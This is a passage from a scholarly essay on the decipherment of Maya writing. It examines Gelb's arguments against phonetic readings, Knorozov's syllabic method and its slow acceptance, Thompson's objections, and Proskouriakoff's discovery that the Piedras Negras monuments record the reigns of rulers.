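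### Undeciphered, therefore not phonetic

Gelb's main reason was a short argument about decipherment. The best proof that Maya writing was not phonetic, he wrote, was "the plain fact that it is still undeciphered". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If people know the language behind a phonetic script, they can decipher the script, and sooner or later they must.
2. Mayan languages are still spoken, so the language behind the glyphs is known.
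3. Nobody has deciphered the glyphs.
4. Therefore the glyphs are not phonetic.

The conclusion does not follow, because "sooner or later" could mean after 1952. To get from the third step to the fourth, Gelb needed the much stronger claim that scholars would already have succeeded by then. The decipherment of Egyptian shows that this claim is unsafe. Kircher's Coptic grammar and vocabulary were in print by 1643, but Champollion did not read the pharaohs' names until the 1820s. For almost 180 years, Gelb's argument would have led to the false conclusion that hieroglyphs were not phonetic.

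The second step is also weaker than it looks. Scholars knew the living Mayan languages, but the inscriptions are in an older Ch'olan language, and few people studying the glyphs knew any Mayan language well.

The circularity comes in with the third step. A failure to decipher a script is evidence against phonetic spelling only if competent people have seriously tried to read it phonetically. Hardly anyone had tried a syllabary on the Maya texts, largely because the leading authorities believed that the script was not phonetic. Their belief helped to produce the failure, and Gelb then used the failure as proof of the belief. Anyone who accepted his proof had one more reason not to try. (The failures of Thomas and Whorf counted for something, but neither man had given a syllabary a fair test.)

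Gelb also used the look of the glyphs to support his view. He thought that a script should grow simpler as it develops into full writing, and he took the elaborate heads that Maya scribes had kept drawing for centuries as a sign of decadence. He doubted that the region's scripts could ever have become real writing without foreign influence. But Egyptian stonecutters carved detailed birds and people for some 3,500 years, in a script that Gelb himself classed as full writing. He may have judged Egyptian differently because Egypt also had cursive scripts for everyday use. The effort that goes into drawing a sign doesn't show whether it stands for a sound. The Maya heads are often just ornate forms of signs that scribes could also draw more simply.

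The revised edition of 1963 still contained the argument from failure. By then Yuri Knorozov had been publishing syllabic readings for eleven years, so the argument's third step had changed from a plain fact to a disputed judgment about those readings.

### Syllabaries without vowels

Gelb's treatment of Egyptian had a similar fault. Since Lepsius, Egyptologists had held that the sound signs of Egyptian stand for one, two or three consonants. Gelb said they stand for syllables whose vowel is unspecified. The mouth sign, usually read as *r*, would then stand for *ra*, *ri*, *ru* or any other syllable that begins with *r*, and the reader would work out which.

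It is hard to think of an inscription that could show which description is right, because a reader does the same thing under both. In an ordinary syllabary, by contrast, *ma* and *mi* have different signs, as they do in Maya. Gelb preferred syllables because he believed that scripts with word signs always developed syllabic signs next. He argued that a development from word signs to consonant signs was "unknown and unthinkable in the history of writing". Egyptian would be the most obvious exception to this rule, but Gelb used the rule itself to argue that Egyptian was not an exception.

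Gelb also had to call Phoenician a syllabary. The Greek alphabet descends from its twenty-two letters, and if those letters stand for consonants, the line that led to Greek skipped the syllabic stage. He had some evidence for his classification. Scribes who later added vowel marks to Hebrew also introduced a mark for the absence of a vowel, which seems unnecessary if a bare letter already meant a consonant alone. But this evidence is not strong, because once some letters carry vowel marks, a reader may want to know whether an unmarked letter has no vowel or merely lacks its mark.

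Ethiopic caused Gelb the opposite problem. It developed from a consonantal script, and in about the fourth century AD its scribes began to alter the shape of each letter to show the vowel that followed. Each sign then stood for a consonant and a vowel together, so the script seems to have moved from consonants towards syllables, the reverse of the order Gelb proposed. He classed Ethiopic and the scripts of India, which work similarly, as forms of alphabet. According to *Script origin and typology, part 1*, an essay on the Language Log website, nothing in these scripts required such labels, and Gelb needed them to save his principle, which the essay calls "contrary to fact".

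The American linguist Peter Daniels, who studied at Chicago, dealt with the problem by adding classes. In 1990 he proposed the name "abjad" for a script of consonant letters, such as Phoenician, and "abugida" for one like Ethiopic, in which each basic sign has a built-in vowel that the scribe can change. With these classes, nobody has to call Phoenician a syllabary or Ethiopic an alphabet, and the history of the two scripts no longer fits a single sequence.

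The sequence also leaves out what happened when people adapted a script to a new language. Coulmas points out in *Writing Systems* that the Semitic consonant alphabet gained vowel letters when the Greeks adopted it, and that meaningful Chinese characters became meaningless syllabic signs when the Japanese adopted them. These are two of the best examples of movement in Gelb's direction, but both changes came with the move to an unrelated language, so they are poor evidence that scripts tend to progress on their own. Coulmas concludes that nobody can tell the history of writing in terms of structure alone.

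The archaeologist Bruce Trigger reached a similar view in "Writing Systems: A Case Study in Cultural Evolution" (1998). He rejected the idea that writing progressed along a single line, and gave more weight to the structure of particular languages and to historical circumstances. Michael Coe, in *Breaking the Maya Code*, attacked the older version of the scheme, in which scripts advance from pictures through ideograms to sounds. He objected that no known script had ever been at the middle stage. Scholars had put Maya there because they thought such a stage had to exist.

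In *Visible Speech* (1989), John DeFrancis, an American specialist in Chinese, grouped scripts by the kind of sound their phonetic signs represent. This put Maya with Sumerian and Chinese as syllabic scripts, and Egyptian with Phoenician as consonantal ones. His scheme removes both of Gelb's mistakes, although it plays down the many word signs in these scripts. Houston, in *Overture to The First Writing*, likewise counts Maya and its Mesoamerican precursors among the first writing systems, along with early cuneiform, Egyptian and Chinese.

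### Can full writing be ideographic?

Gelb and Thompson both thought that Maya had little phonetic spelling. Thompson still considered the glyphs a fully developed script, but Gelb thought that a system without regular phonetic signs could not be full writing. If Gelb was right, any system that fit Thompson's description would be much more limited than Egyptian or Chinese.

Peter Du Ponceau, a French-born lawyer and linguist in Philadelphia, had made the general case in an 1838 dissertation on Chinese writing. Europeans commonly believed that Chinese characters stood for ideas. Their proof was that educated Japanese and Vietnamese could read them without speaking Chinese. Du Ponceau answered that these readers had either learned written Chinese as a language or used the characters for words in their own languages, and he concluded that the characters represent words. He called ideographic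 writing "a creature of the imagination", possible only for very limited purposes. He argued that people who can speak already think and communicate in words, so any writing they devise will represent those words or their parts.

The belief survived him, and between 1936 and 1940 two specialists in early China, Herrlee Creel and Peter Boodberg, argued about it in scholarly journals. Creel maintained that the Chinese had developed their script by making it suggestive to the eye, and that Westerners underrated this because they assumed all writing must become phonetic. Boodberg replied that the characters had always stood for spoken words. He wanted scholars to drop the term "ideograph" and to look for sound even in characters that seemed to be composed for meaning alone.

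The Chinese character for *mā*, "mother", joins "woman" to "horse" because the word for "horse" is *mǎ*. The character for *hǎo*, "good", joins "woman" to "child", and neither part is an obvious clue to the sound. Creel could point to many characters like the one for *hǎo*, especially in the oldest texts. In *The Chinese Language* (1984), DeFrancis reports that 334 of 977 characters from the Shang dynasty, in the second millennium BC, have a phonetic part, or about a third. In a dictionary of about AD 100, the proportion is 7,697 out of 9,353, or 82 percent.

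Creel had a reasonable point about how the early characters were made, but that does not determine what they stood for. The character that joins a woman and a child is read *hǎo*, "good". A reader can't substitute another Chinese word for "good", as he could if the character expressed only the idea, so the character is a logogram whatever its inventor had in mind. Boodberg was right about this, though he looked for hidden sounds in nearly every character and had to suppose lost pronunciations that are difficult to check.

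DeFrancis went further than either of them. He defined full writing as a system that can convey any thought, and wrote that a full ideographic system "never has been, and never can be". He thought it would need far more symbols than anyone could learn. Scribes avoid this problem by using the rebus. Valério and Ferrara, who study how picture-based scripts began, quote his remark that pictographs "used as pictographs lead nowhere", and they too regard the step to representing sound as the invention of writing.

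The British linguist Geoffrey Sampson gave perhaps the best reply in *Writing Systems* (1985). Mathematical notation already expresses complicated statements that a Finn and a Spaniard can both follow without sharing a language. Sampson saw no reason in principle why a society could not keep adding conventions to such a notation until it could express as much as speech. His example of a non-phonetic message was weaker. It was a drawing on birch bark by a young woman of the Yukaghir, a people of Siberia, which he took for a love letter. DeFrancis traced it to a report from the 1890s and found that it came from a party game in which the onlookers, who knew the young woman, guessed what she meant.

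Losing the example does not refute the argument. DeFrancis's point about memory is not decisive either, because a notation can build many symbols from a few parts. In 1949 the engineer Charles Bliss published a system of this kind, now called Blissymbolics, and since 1971 teachers have used it with children who cannot speak. Sign languages show that a full language does not need sound. But Sampson accepted that a notation as rich as speech would amount to a second language that existed only on paper. Its users would have to learn a fixed vocabulary and grammar, and its signs would then stand for the words of that language. Kircher and Thompson had imagined something different, a script that a learned person could understand from the associations of its pictures.

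In "The Puzzle of Ideography" (2023), the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin offered another explanation of why nobody has built such a notation. He thinks the difficulty is getting people to agree on what the signs mean, not getting them to remember the signs. People talking face to face can notice and correct a misunderstanding within seconds, which keeps the meanings of a community's spoken words roughly fixed. Readers usually cannot question the writer, so people come to understand purely visual signs differently unless the signs are confined to a narrow subject such as mathematics or music. Writers who spell out speech can rely on the agreement that speakers have already reached. If Morin is right, DeFrancis's "never has been" is sound, but his "never can be" goes beyond the evidence.

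## Knorozov's phonetic method and its slow acceptance

In 1945 the German scholar Paul Schellhas, who had identified the glyphs of the main Maya gods half a century earlier, argued that Maya writing was undecipherable in principle. Seven years later Yuri Knorozov (1922–1999), a Soviet scholar who had studied Egyptology in Moscow, published the readings that began its decipherment. Knorozov (1952), in *The Ancient Writing of Central America*, complained that after a century of work scholars could identify only about as many glyphs as Landa had listed, and mostly did not know how those glyphs sounded. Schellhas had used the pictures below the glyphs to work out what the glyphs meant, whereas Knorozov used the same pictures to check proposed sounds.

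### One sign, several functions

Knorozov started from scripts that people could already read, and took his worked examples from Egyptian and Chinese. In both scripts, one sign can have different functions in different words. The Chinese character for *nǚ*, "woman", writes that word when it stands alone. In *jiě*, "elder sister", it is silent and shows that the word concerns a woman, while the other half of the character suggests the sound. In *nú*, "slave", it suggests the sound, and the sign beside it, a hand, is silent.

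Knorozov concluded that a decipherer should classify a sign by its function in a particular text, not by what it depicts. (He used "ideogram" to mean a logogram, a sign with both a sound and a meaning.) In *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, Zender (2017) traces this approach to Champollion and credits Knorozov with making it standard among Mayanists.

Knorozov's view that a sign could have different functions in different words removed a difficulty that had troubled Eric Thompson. Thompson accepted that Landa's *cu* wrote the first part of *cuch*, "burden", but the same sign also appears in a day sign and in several month signs whose names contain no *cu*. He therefore split the sign into two variants, one with an extra element like a bunch of grapes. Knorozov saw no need for this split. Specialists now read the sign as either *ku* or *tuun*.

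Knorozov's argument that Maya had to be a mixed script was weaker. He wrote that no people had ever used a mainly ideographic script, so the Maya had not either, which is a reasonable generalization from known scripts. He also wrote that priests who controlled writing had never replaced it with an alphabet, so the Maya priests' script could not be purely phonetic. This depends on a theory about priests, and even if the theory is true, priests could have invented a syllabary, which is also purely phonetic. The Maya books were better evidence. They have recognizable pictures among the signs, several signs packed into one block, and no fixed spelling. In *The Writing of the Ancient Maya* (1955), Knorozov counted about 270 signs in the books, about 170 of them common.

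He also defended Landa. All of Landa's signs occur in the Maya books, and scholars had relied on his calendar signs for decades. Landa's list even has separate signs for *cu* and *ku*, now spelled *ku* and *k'u*. Mayan languages distinguish a plain *k* from *k'*, a *k* with a catch in the throat, and Spanish does not, so Landa is unlikely to have invented the difference.

Knorozov thought that most of the sound signs in Landa's list stood for syllables but that some could also stand for a single consonant, especially at the end of a word. Later summaries tend to imply that he treated the list as a pure syllabary. He also took Landa's odd spellings of "noose" and "water" as proof that scribes sometimes reversed the order of signs, but the names of the Spanish letters explain those spellings better.

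### Turkey, dog and eleven

A typical passage in the Maya books has a few glyphs above a picture. Knorozov concentrated on animals because the zoologist G. M. Allen and the Mayanist Alfred Tozzer had already identified the species. He warned that text and picture do not always match. One passage in the Dresden Codex has nearly identical sentences above pictures of different actions.

If de Rosny was right to read Landa's *cu* and the sign after it as *cutz*, "turkey" (now spelled *kutz*), the second sign had to supply the *tz*. Knorozov found the same sign at the start of a glyph that regularly appears above pictures of dogs. The next sign in that glyph is one that Landa had labelled L. Together the two signs give *tz* and *l*, which fits *tzul*, a Yucatec word for "dog".

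Earlier scholars had explained the glyph for "dog" as an ideogram, taking its first sign for a drawing of a dog's ribs and its second for a minor addition. But the "ribs" also occur in the glyph for "turkey", above pictures with no dog in them. Knorozov complained that scholars had kept calling such glyphs signs for a dog. Reading the "ribs" as the sound *tz*, which both words contain, explains why the sign appears in both glyphs.

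Accounts of the decipherment usually add a third word, although Knorozov did not use it in the 1952 article. In the tables of the Dresden book, a reader can calculate a missing number from the numbers around it. In one place where the number must be eleven, the scribe wrote three signs instead of bars and dots. The first is damaged, but the second is the L from "dog" and the third is the *ku* from "turkey", which fit *buluk*, the Yucatec word for "eleven".

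| Modern spelling | Word | Independent evidence of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *ku-tzu* | *kutz*, "turkey" | a picture of a turkey; the glyph also replaces a turkey's head in a list of offerings |
| *tzu-lu* | *tzul*, "dog" | pictures of dogs |
| (*bu*)-*lu-ku* | *buluk*, "eleven" | arithmetic |

A value that works in several words is much less likely to be a lucky guess than one that works only in "turkey". If the value proposed for the second sign in "turkey" were wrong, it would have to combine with *l* by chance to form a word for "dog". With about eighty possible syllables and only one suitable word, the chance of that is roughly one in eighty. The chance of two such coincidences is about one in 6,400.

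Coincidence was more likely than this suggests, because in 1952 Knorozov required only the consonant to match. That leaves about sixteen possibilities instead of eighty, so two chance matches would happen about once in 256 tries. He could also choose which words to show his readers, so the number of further examples is important.

A picture in the Madrid Codex shows a turkey hanging from a tree in a noose. Above it are the signs *u*, *l*, *e* and the glyph for "turkey". With Landa's values this reads *u le kutz*, "his noose" and "turkey", and *le* is the word Landa had used as his first example. Knorozov remarked that decipherers had overlooked it for a hundred years.

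The calendar provided another check. Scribes normally wrote the month Muan with the head of an owl, because the owl had the same name. One page of the Dresden book has a different glyph, containing a spiral, among the dates. Thompson and other calendar specialists already agreed that it meant Muan. Knorozov read the spiral as *mu* and found it again beside Landa's U and L in *ulum*, another word for "turkey". That passage has no picture, only a peccary and an owl in the same list, so it is weaker support than the dogs.

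Zender requires "a redundancy of proof" for a strong reading, and these examples begin to meet that standard. Knorozov ranked his own results similarly in *The Problem of Deciphering Mayan Writing*, an article from the early 1960s. He considered his readings of syllabic signs the most reliable because each sign could be checked in several words. His readings of word signs were more provisional because he had to borrow a word from sixteenth-century Yucatec and assume that it had not changed.

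### The silent last vowel

The last vowel of *ku-tzu* is silent, but the scribe still had to choose which vowel to write. Knorozov proposed synharmony, the rule that the silent vowel usually repeats the one before it.

In 1952 he had not yet turned this into a rule of spelling. He wrote only that vowels within Mayan words tend to match, though not always, so that "bloody" could be *kikil* or *kikel*. He inferred that scribes did not always write vowels and that the vowel of a syllabic sign could vary. This gave him too much freedom in reading signs. He read one sign as *mo* in "parrot" and as *mu* in "owl", and noted only that its vowel was unstable.

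As a spelling rule, synharmony removes most of that freedom. The last vowel in "turkey" is silent and should be *u* under the rule, so the sign should be *tzu*. The same sign comes first in "dog", where its vowel is pronounced, and *tzul* does begin with *tzu*. The silent vowel of "dog" should also be *u*, so its last sign should be *lu*, which is the reading required in the middle of *buluk*. The silent vowel of *buluk* should be *u* too, and its last sign is Landa's *cu*, the sign that began the chain. The three words therefore agree on the vowels as well as the consonants.

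The rule of synharmony has many exceptions, including one of Knorozov's first readings. He read a glyph above a king vulture as *k'uch*, combining Landa's *k'u* with the hand sign that begins *chikin*, "west". Under synharmony, the second sign should be *chu*, but the hand is *chi*.

Lacadena and Wichmann (2019) argue that these mismatches are meaningful. Following a proposal by Stephen Houston, David Stuart and John Robertson, they say that scribes used the silent vowel to distinguish a short vowel from a long one and from one with a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh".

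| Spelling | Word | What the silent vowel indicates |
|---|---|---|
| *yo-po* | *yop*, "leaf" | same vowel: short |
| *ba-ki* | *baak*, "captive" | *i* after *a*: long |
| *ba-tz'u* | *ba'tz'*, "howler monkey" | *u* after *a*: glottal stop |

Linguists can test this rule for exceptions, at least in part, by using the living Mayan languages to work out which words once had long vowels. Without such a test, the rule could easily become a way of excusing failures. *Consonant deletion, obligatory synharmony, typical suffixing* (2010) gives a rival explanation, in which the unexpected vowels belong to suffixes that the words commonly took, and scribes left out the last consonant of the suffix. The two explanations differ on what *ba-ki* indicates about the word's pronunciation, but neither casts doubt on the readings *ba* and *ki*.

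### Knorozov's mistakes

Many of Knorozov's individual readings were wrong. In 1955 he gave the hand sign the value *che* because it also seemed to write *che*, "deer". That value did not fit *chikin*, "west", so he suggested that the ancient word might have been *chekin*. The mistake was in his word for "deer", which is *chij* in the inscriptions, and the hand has the value *chi* in both words.

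He explained other mismatches in the same way. His values for the glyph "south" gave *mahal*, while the Yucatec word is *nohol*, and he attributed the difference to changes in pronunciation over the centuries. Pronunciation does change, but a decipherer who can appeal to unknown changes whenever a reading fails rarely has to give up a value.

The 1955 article also allowed too many kinds of sound sign. Besides signs for vowels and for syllables such as *ku*, Knorozov accepted signs for a vowel plus a consonant, such as *ah* and *et*, and for closed syllables, such as *bal*. Specialists now recognize only signs for vowels and for syllables that end in a vowel, and treat most of the rest as logograms. Knorozov also assumed that scribes could turn signs on their side, reverse their order, or leave one out. Scribes sometimes did these things, but each extra option makes it easier to find a word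 that fits.

Knorozov's sources were part of the problem. *Correspondence between Frans Blom and Yuriy Knorozov* (Sheseña 2020) includes a translation of a letter from May 1956 in which Knorozov told Blom that the only Mayan dictionary he had was the colonial Yucatec one from Motul, and asked for others. He also warned Blom that his own articles were already somewhat out of date and that some of the interpretations had "turned out to be erroneous". Three years later he suggested that the Classic-period texts might be in Ch'ol, which is close to the modern view that their language was Ch'olan.

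Some of Knorozov's correct readings were not new, either. According to RFE/RL's *Yuri Knorozov*, he acknowledged that he had drawn heavily on Landa and Cyrus Thomas. But his 1952 article lists Thomas and de Rosny among the scholars who had got nothing but curiosities from Landa's alphabet. Knorozov later wrote that he had not seen de Rosny's 1876 study until 1956. Thomas, though, had never tied his readings together in a system that kept the vowels consistent.

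In 1960 mathematicians in Novosibirsk tried to read the Maya books with a computer. They published 64 words, written with 87 signs, and proposed new values for only three of those signs. Knorozov thought the close agreement with earlier readings could not be a coincidence, but he noticed that many of the computer's mistakes had already appeared in earlier publications. The computer's results are therefore poor independent evidence for those readings, since two methods that start from the same assumptions can reach the same wrong answer.

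### Thompson's replies

Thompson first replied in 1953, in a review for the Mexican journal *Yan*. He opened by ridiculing Soviet claims to scientific "firsts". The Soviet editors had partly provoked this with a preface that credited Knorozov's success to Marxism-Leninism, but the ridicule had no bearing on whether the same sign appeared in the spellings of "turkey" and "dog".

In 1956 Thompson complained to Blom that Knorozov had called the work of Western scholars "useless". Sheseña considers this accusation false, but Knorozov had written something close to it in 1955. He said that recent American work had hopelessly confused the question, and that its few acceptable readings were drowning in absurd ones and contributed nothing to understanding the system as a whole. Thompson had reason to be offended, and Knorozov had been unfair to the work on the calendar.

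Thompson's main scholarly reply was his 1959 article in *American Antiquity*, in which he reasonably called for a fresh look at the historical sources. But not all of those sources favored him. According to the colonial report from Mérida, which Blom had pointed out in 1933, each Maya letter was a syllable. Knorozov also noticed that Thompson himself had already accepted one of Landa's syllables, reading a common sign as *ti*, though only when it was a prefix.

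He also argued that if Knorozov was right, decipherment should have sped up enormously, because "each new phonetic reading makes solution of the remainder easier". Zender and colleagues quote this objection and take it seriously, since they themselves identified the syllabic sign *we* some six decades after Knorozov's first article.

This was a better argument than Gelb's claim that an undeciphered script could not be phonetic, because it concerned a particular method and included a standard for judging its success. Knorozov did produce more readings. By his own count, his 1955 publications covered 150 signs, 200 words and 30 sentences. But a large number of proposed readings was not the acceleration Thompson meant, and he could reasonably ask how many were secure.

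He was wrong about how soon the test could give a result. A new syllable helps only with words that contain it, and some syllables are rare. Maya writing also has hundreds of logograms, and each needs its own evidence. Above all, the pace depends on how many people are trying, and in 1959 very few were, partly because Thompson had said that the method did not work.

Thompson did not adopt the phonetic approach in his 1962 catalogue of Maya signs. The catalogue still helped researchers who did, because it lists where each sign occurs. They could use it to find new words in which to test a proposed syllable.

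### From Blom's letters to Stuart's syllables

The Soviet newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* reported the decipherment in the summer of 1952, before Knorozov's article appeared (Beliaev, *El desciframiento de la escritura maya por Yuri Knórosov*, 2025). Beliaev also follows the story through Mexican newspapers up to 1957. The Soviet embassy in Mexico City published a Spanish translation of the article in May 1953, so lack of access explains little of the delay outside the Soviet Union.

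Blom asked the embassy for information and received five copies that July. By his own account he eventually obtained a dozen, which he sent to colleagues in the United States. In September 1955 he wrote to Knorozov, and the two exchanged publications. Blom's biographer Robert Brunhouse thought Blom did not accept the decipherment, while Sheseña believes he was surely convinced. The letters are not enough to prove either view. Blom spread Knorozov's work and did not join Thompson's criticism, but he never supported the readings in print.

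The Swedish linguist Tor Ulving reviewed Knorozov's work favorably in the journal *Ethnos* in 1955. Knorozov presented his work at a congress in Copenhagen the following year, and in 1958 the leading American journal in the field published an article of his. *The Problem of the Study of the Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* (Knorozov, 1958) opens with the claim that the Maya, Zapotecs and Olmecs, as well as the Quechua and Aymara of the Andes, had writing of the same type as Egypt and China. Few scholars accept this for the Andes, and the claim probably did not reassure skeptical readers.

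In 1962 the American archaeologist David Kelley argued publicly for Knorozov's approach. Knorozov's first examples had come from the books, but during the 1960s Kelley applied the method to stone inscriptions. At Chichen Itza, he read the signs *k'a-k'u-pa-ka-la* as K'ak'upakal, the name of a war leader mentioned in colonial sources. Landa had recorded the *k'u* sign, and Knorozov had found it written twice in *k'uk'*, "quetzal". Kelley's reading was a stronger test than another animal's name would have been, because the leader's name came from historical records and no picture suggested it.

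Scholars could check the other syllables in the name at Palenque. Scribes there wrote the name of King Pakal, which means "shield", either with a picture of a shield or with the syllables *pa-ka-la*.

Knorozov published a monograph in 1963, and Sophie Coe's English translation of selected chapters followed in 1967. In a 1973 paper, Floyd Lounsbury, a linguist at Yale, read a very common title as *ajaw*, "lord", a word that scribes often finished with the syllabic sign *wa* as a phonetic complement. At the Palenque meeting that year, he and other scholars combined phonetic readings with the history of the kings.

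In 1987 the young American epigrapher David Stuart published *Ten Phonetic Syllables*, a short study that proposed values for ten syllables and tested them across many texts. A single value could help explain several words. The syllable *tz'i*, for example, appears in *u-tz'i-bi*, "his writing", on painted pots, and in *yi-tz'i-na*, "his younger brother". By then so many values were known that epigraphers could quickly find words to confirm or refute a new one. Thirty-five years after Knorozov's first article, decipherment had accelerated as Thompson had asked.

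Kettunen and Helmke estimate that specialists can sound out about 80 percent of Maya signs and understand about 60 percent with varying degrees of certainty. These are percentages of the distinct signs, not of lines of text. Many of the unread signs are rare, so a specialist can probably sound out more than 80 percent of an ordinary inscription.

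## Proskouriakoff and the discovery that the inscriptions record history

How a script works and what its texts are about are separate questions. A row of pictures can celebrate a king without representing sounds, for example. But Maya scholars of the early twentieth century tended to answer the two questions together. According to Nielsen (2003), the established view in the 1920s was that the script had no signs for sounds and that the inscriptions contained observations of the calendar and the sky but no history.

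Knorozov's syllabic readings challenged only the claim about sounds. A study of the dates on the monuments of a single city, Piedras Negras, disproved the claim about history without depending on the sound of any glyph.

### Why the texts seemed to contain no history

Some early observers thought the inscriptions recorded history. The American traveller John Lloyd Stephens, who published a description of Copan in 1841, guessed that its inscriptions recorded the city's past and its kings. MexConnect's *Primary sources of Maya history* counts him and his companion, the artist Frederick Catherwood, among the first to speculate that the script was at least partly phonetic. Stephens was right about both, but he had no way to test his guesses. In 1901 Charles Bowditch, a wealthy amateur who supported Harvard's work in the region, proposed that the monuments of Piedras Negras recorded the lives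 of its kings, according to Archaeology's *Translating Maya History* (2011).

Morley, too, expected the inscriptions to describe historical events when he wrote his introduction of 1915. By 1946 he held the opposite view, according to a Penn Museum history of the decipherment. Thompson put that view most strongly in the 1959 Spanish edition of one of his books. *Two Letters to Tatiana Proskouriakoff from J. Eric S. Thompson (1958-1959)* (Callaway 2014) translates the passage. Thompson wrote that nobody had definitely recognized the name of any place or person, and that the Maya might never have carved one. As far as he knew, more than 1,000 inscribed monuments dealt exclusively with time, the moon, Venus, the calendar, and the gods and rituals connected with them.

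The inference that the inscriptions were about the calendar had some support. Revista de la Universidad's *Nuevas tendencias en el descifre de la escritura maya* (1970) notes that a great many monuments carry little more than a date. But scholars could read only the parts about the calendar, so what they had read would have seemed to confirm the inference whatever the rest said.

### Berlin's emblem glyphs

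In 1958 Heinrich Berlin, a German-born scholar who lived in Mexico, drew attention to a kind of glyph with three parts. Two of the parts stay much the same from city to city, but the large main sign changes, for example between Palenque and Tikal.

Berlin called these "emblem glyphs". Houston (1986), in *Problematic Emblem Glyphs*, explains that Berlin chose a neutral name because "place name" or "lineage glyph" would have implied that he knew which the main sign stood for. Specialists now read the constant parts as *k'uhul ajaw*, and Barrois and García (2011), in *El Glifo-Emblema, un glifo dinástico maya*, translate the whole glyph as "divine lord of X". Berlin's caution was sensible, because the glyph does not simply indicate where a monument stands. Kings in the Petexbatun region, well south of Tikal, used Tikal's emblem because their dynasty came from there.

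Emblem glyphs were hard to explain if the inscriptions were purely astronomical. The moon's phases are the same at Palenque and Tikal, so recording them would not require a sign specific to one city. The glyphs did not refute Thompson, though, because a local god might also have had his own sign.

### Monuments in sets

Tatiana Proskouriakoff (1909–1985) was born in Siberia, grew up in Pennsylvania and trained as an architect. She graduated in 1930, when hardly anyone was building. Graham (1990) says in *Tatiana Proskouriakoff 1909-1985* that she began making drawings for a museum curator mostly to avoid boredom, which led to an unpaid place on the 1936 expedition to Piedras Negras. She spent two seasons there surveying and drawing, so she knew which monument stood in front of which building.

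In a 1961 account published by the Penn Museum, Proskouriakoff traces her discovery to a correction that had seemed of purely academic interest. In 1943 Thompson changed the date of Stela 14, one of the city's upright carved slabs, from AD 800 to 761. It shows a figure seated in a niche above a ladder marked with footprints, and Thompson took such figures for gods. The new date made Stela 14 the first monument in front of its temple. Several years later Proskouriakoff realized that every stela with such a scene was the first in its location. The Maya had then added another stela in the same place every five years, until a new "niche" stela began another set near a different temple.

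Some of these stelae show a sacrificed victim at the foot of the ladder, so Proskouriakoff at first thought, incorrectly, that the scene might represent the victim's rise to the sky at the dedication of a temple. She searched the texts for a glyph that meant human sacrifice.

She found that each "niche" stela had a date slightly earlier than its own, followed by a glyph that looks like a head with a bandage tied round it, which Thompson had nicknamed the "toothache glyph". Each set also had a date between twelve and thirty-one years before the toothache date, with a glyph known as the "upended frog". Later stelae often marked anniversaries of these dates, but only within the same set.

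No inscription from the time of the frog date records it. Scribes first mentioned it after the toothache date, sometimes three decades later, and from then on treated it as worth celebrating. The event most often celebrated only in retrospect is the birth of somebody who later becomes important. Proskouriakoff (1960) uses this argument in *Historical Implications of a Pattern of Dates at Piedras Negras, Guatemala* to propose that the frog marks a ruler's birth, or perhaps his name day, and the toothache his accession. The seated figure in the niche would then be a new king on his throne.

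### One ruler's dates

The dates of a king specialists now call K'inich Yo'nal Ahk II show how the intervals work. The five places of a full Maya date count units of 144,000, 7,200, 360, 20 and 1 days.

| Event | Maya date | Year |
|---|---|---|
| upended frog (birth) | 9.11.12.7.2 | AD 664 |
| toothache (accession) | 9.12.14.13.1 | AD 687 |
| toothache in the next set (his successor's accession) | 9.14.18.3.13 | AD 729 |

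Subtracting the first date from the second gives 1.2.5.19, or

7,200 + 2 × 360 + 5 × 20 + 19 = 8,039 days

The king was therefore twenty-two when he came to the throne. The same subtraction for the third date gives 23,691 days, so his successor took over almost sixty-five years after the king's birth. A carved lintel from the city provides a check on the third date by giving a day in AD 749 as the twenty-year anniversary of the successor's accession.

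Proskouriakoff knew the full span of only three sets. They came to 60, 64 and 56 years, which greatly encouraged her, but three figures are not many, and a cycle of rituals could also last about sixty years. Her next test was better. If both dates in a set belonged to one person, the same name should follow the frog and toothache glyphs, and each set should have a different name. She found both patterns. The names had three or four glyphs, and scribes sometimes omitted or replaced one, but within a set the first glyph of the name was always the same after both dates.

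She still had to show that the names belonged to the people in the carvings. The backs of Stelae 1 and 2, from the same king's reign, show a figure in a long robe. Many Mayanists had thought the robe was a male priest's. Both texts give the figure a birth date in AD 674 and put a woman's face in front of the name. On Stela 3 a small figure sits beside the robed one, and the text adds a second birth date with another female name. That date is thirty-three years after the woman's birth and only three years before the last date on the stela.

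So the text implies a girl of about three, and the sculptor carved a child. She is missing from Stela 1, which the Maya put up before she was born. This match is perhaps the most persuasive evidence of all, because the carving is independent of the calculation. Proskouriakoff thought that a mother and daughter suited a theme of marriage and descent, and would be difficult to reconcile with a religious one.

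### What an astronomical record should look like

The rival view also made predictions, even if its supporters seldom spelled them out.

| At Piedras Negras | If the dates were chosen for the sky | If the dates belong to reigns |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that overlap in time share no dates except, rarely, the ends of calendar periods | They should share many, since every temple is under the same sky | Each person has his own dates |
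| The anniversaries of an event stop after some decades | A cycle in the sky goes on | The celebrations end with the ruler |
| Different names follow the same two glyphs in different sets | The same event should get much the same description | Each ruler has his own name |

Scholars could still have defended an astronomical explanation of the dates. Thompson believed that Maya priests had disagreed about the length of the year, and each temple might have kept its own calculations. Proskouriakoff therefore examined the astronomical meanings that scholars had already proposed for particular dates. Some dates were supposed to mark a position of the moon. Others were "determinants", which Teeple had explained as corrections for the drift between the 365-day calendar and the true year. If scribes had chosen the dates for these reasons, dates with the same astronomical meaning ought to have the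 same kind of glyph beside them. She found no relation between the glyphs and the proposed meanings. The glyphs instead matched the events shown in the carvings, especially on lintels at Yaxchilan, a city farther up the river.

The inscriptions record astronomy as well as history. The moon's age follows many of the dates, and Proskouriakoff suggested that the Maya recorded a king's birth and accession partly to help predict the fortunes of his reign.

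### Thompson's concession

Proskouriakoff kept Thompson informed as she worked. In July 1958 he congratulated her on the sets of monuments but objected that her theory "makes very long reigns". He calculated that eight Aztec rulers had averaged sixteen years and English monarchs since 1702 had averaged 22.5. He argued that the Maya, with a tropical climate and no medical knowledge, should have been closer to the Aztecs. He was also willing to bet that they had no infant rulers.

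Thompson's objection was fair, since on Proskouriakoff's theory the king born in 664 reigned for almost forty-three years. But an average does not rule out long individual reigns, as his own example of Elizabeth I shows. He was also wrong about young rulers. Callaway mentions kings at Naranjo and Palenque who came to the throne at about twelve. Cities also put up more monuments during long reigns, so the reigns that are easiest to reconstruct may well be longer than average.

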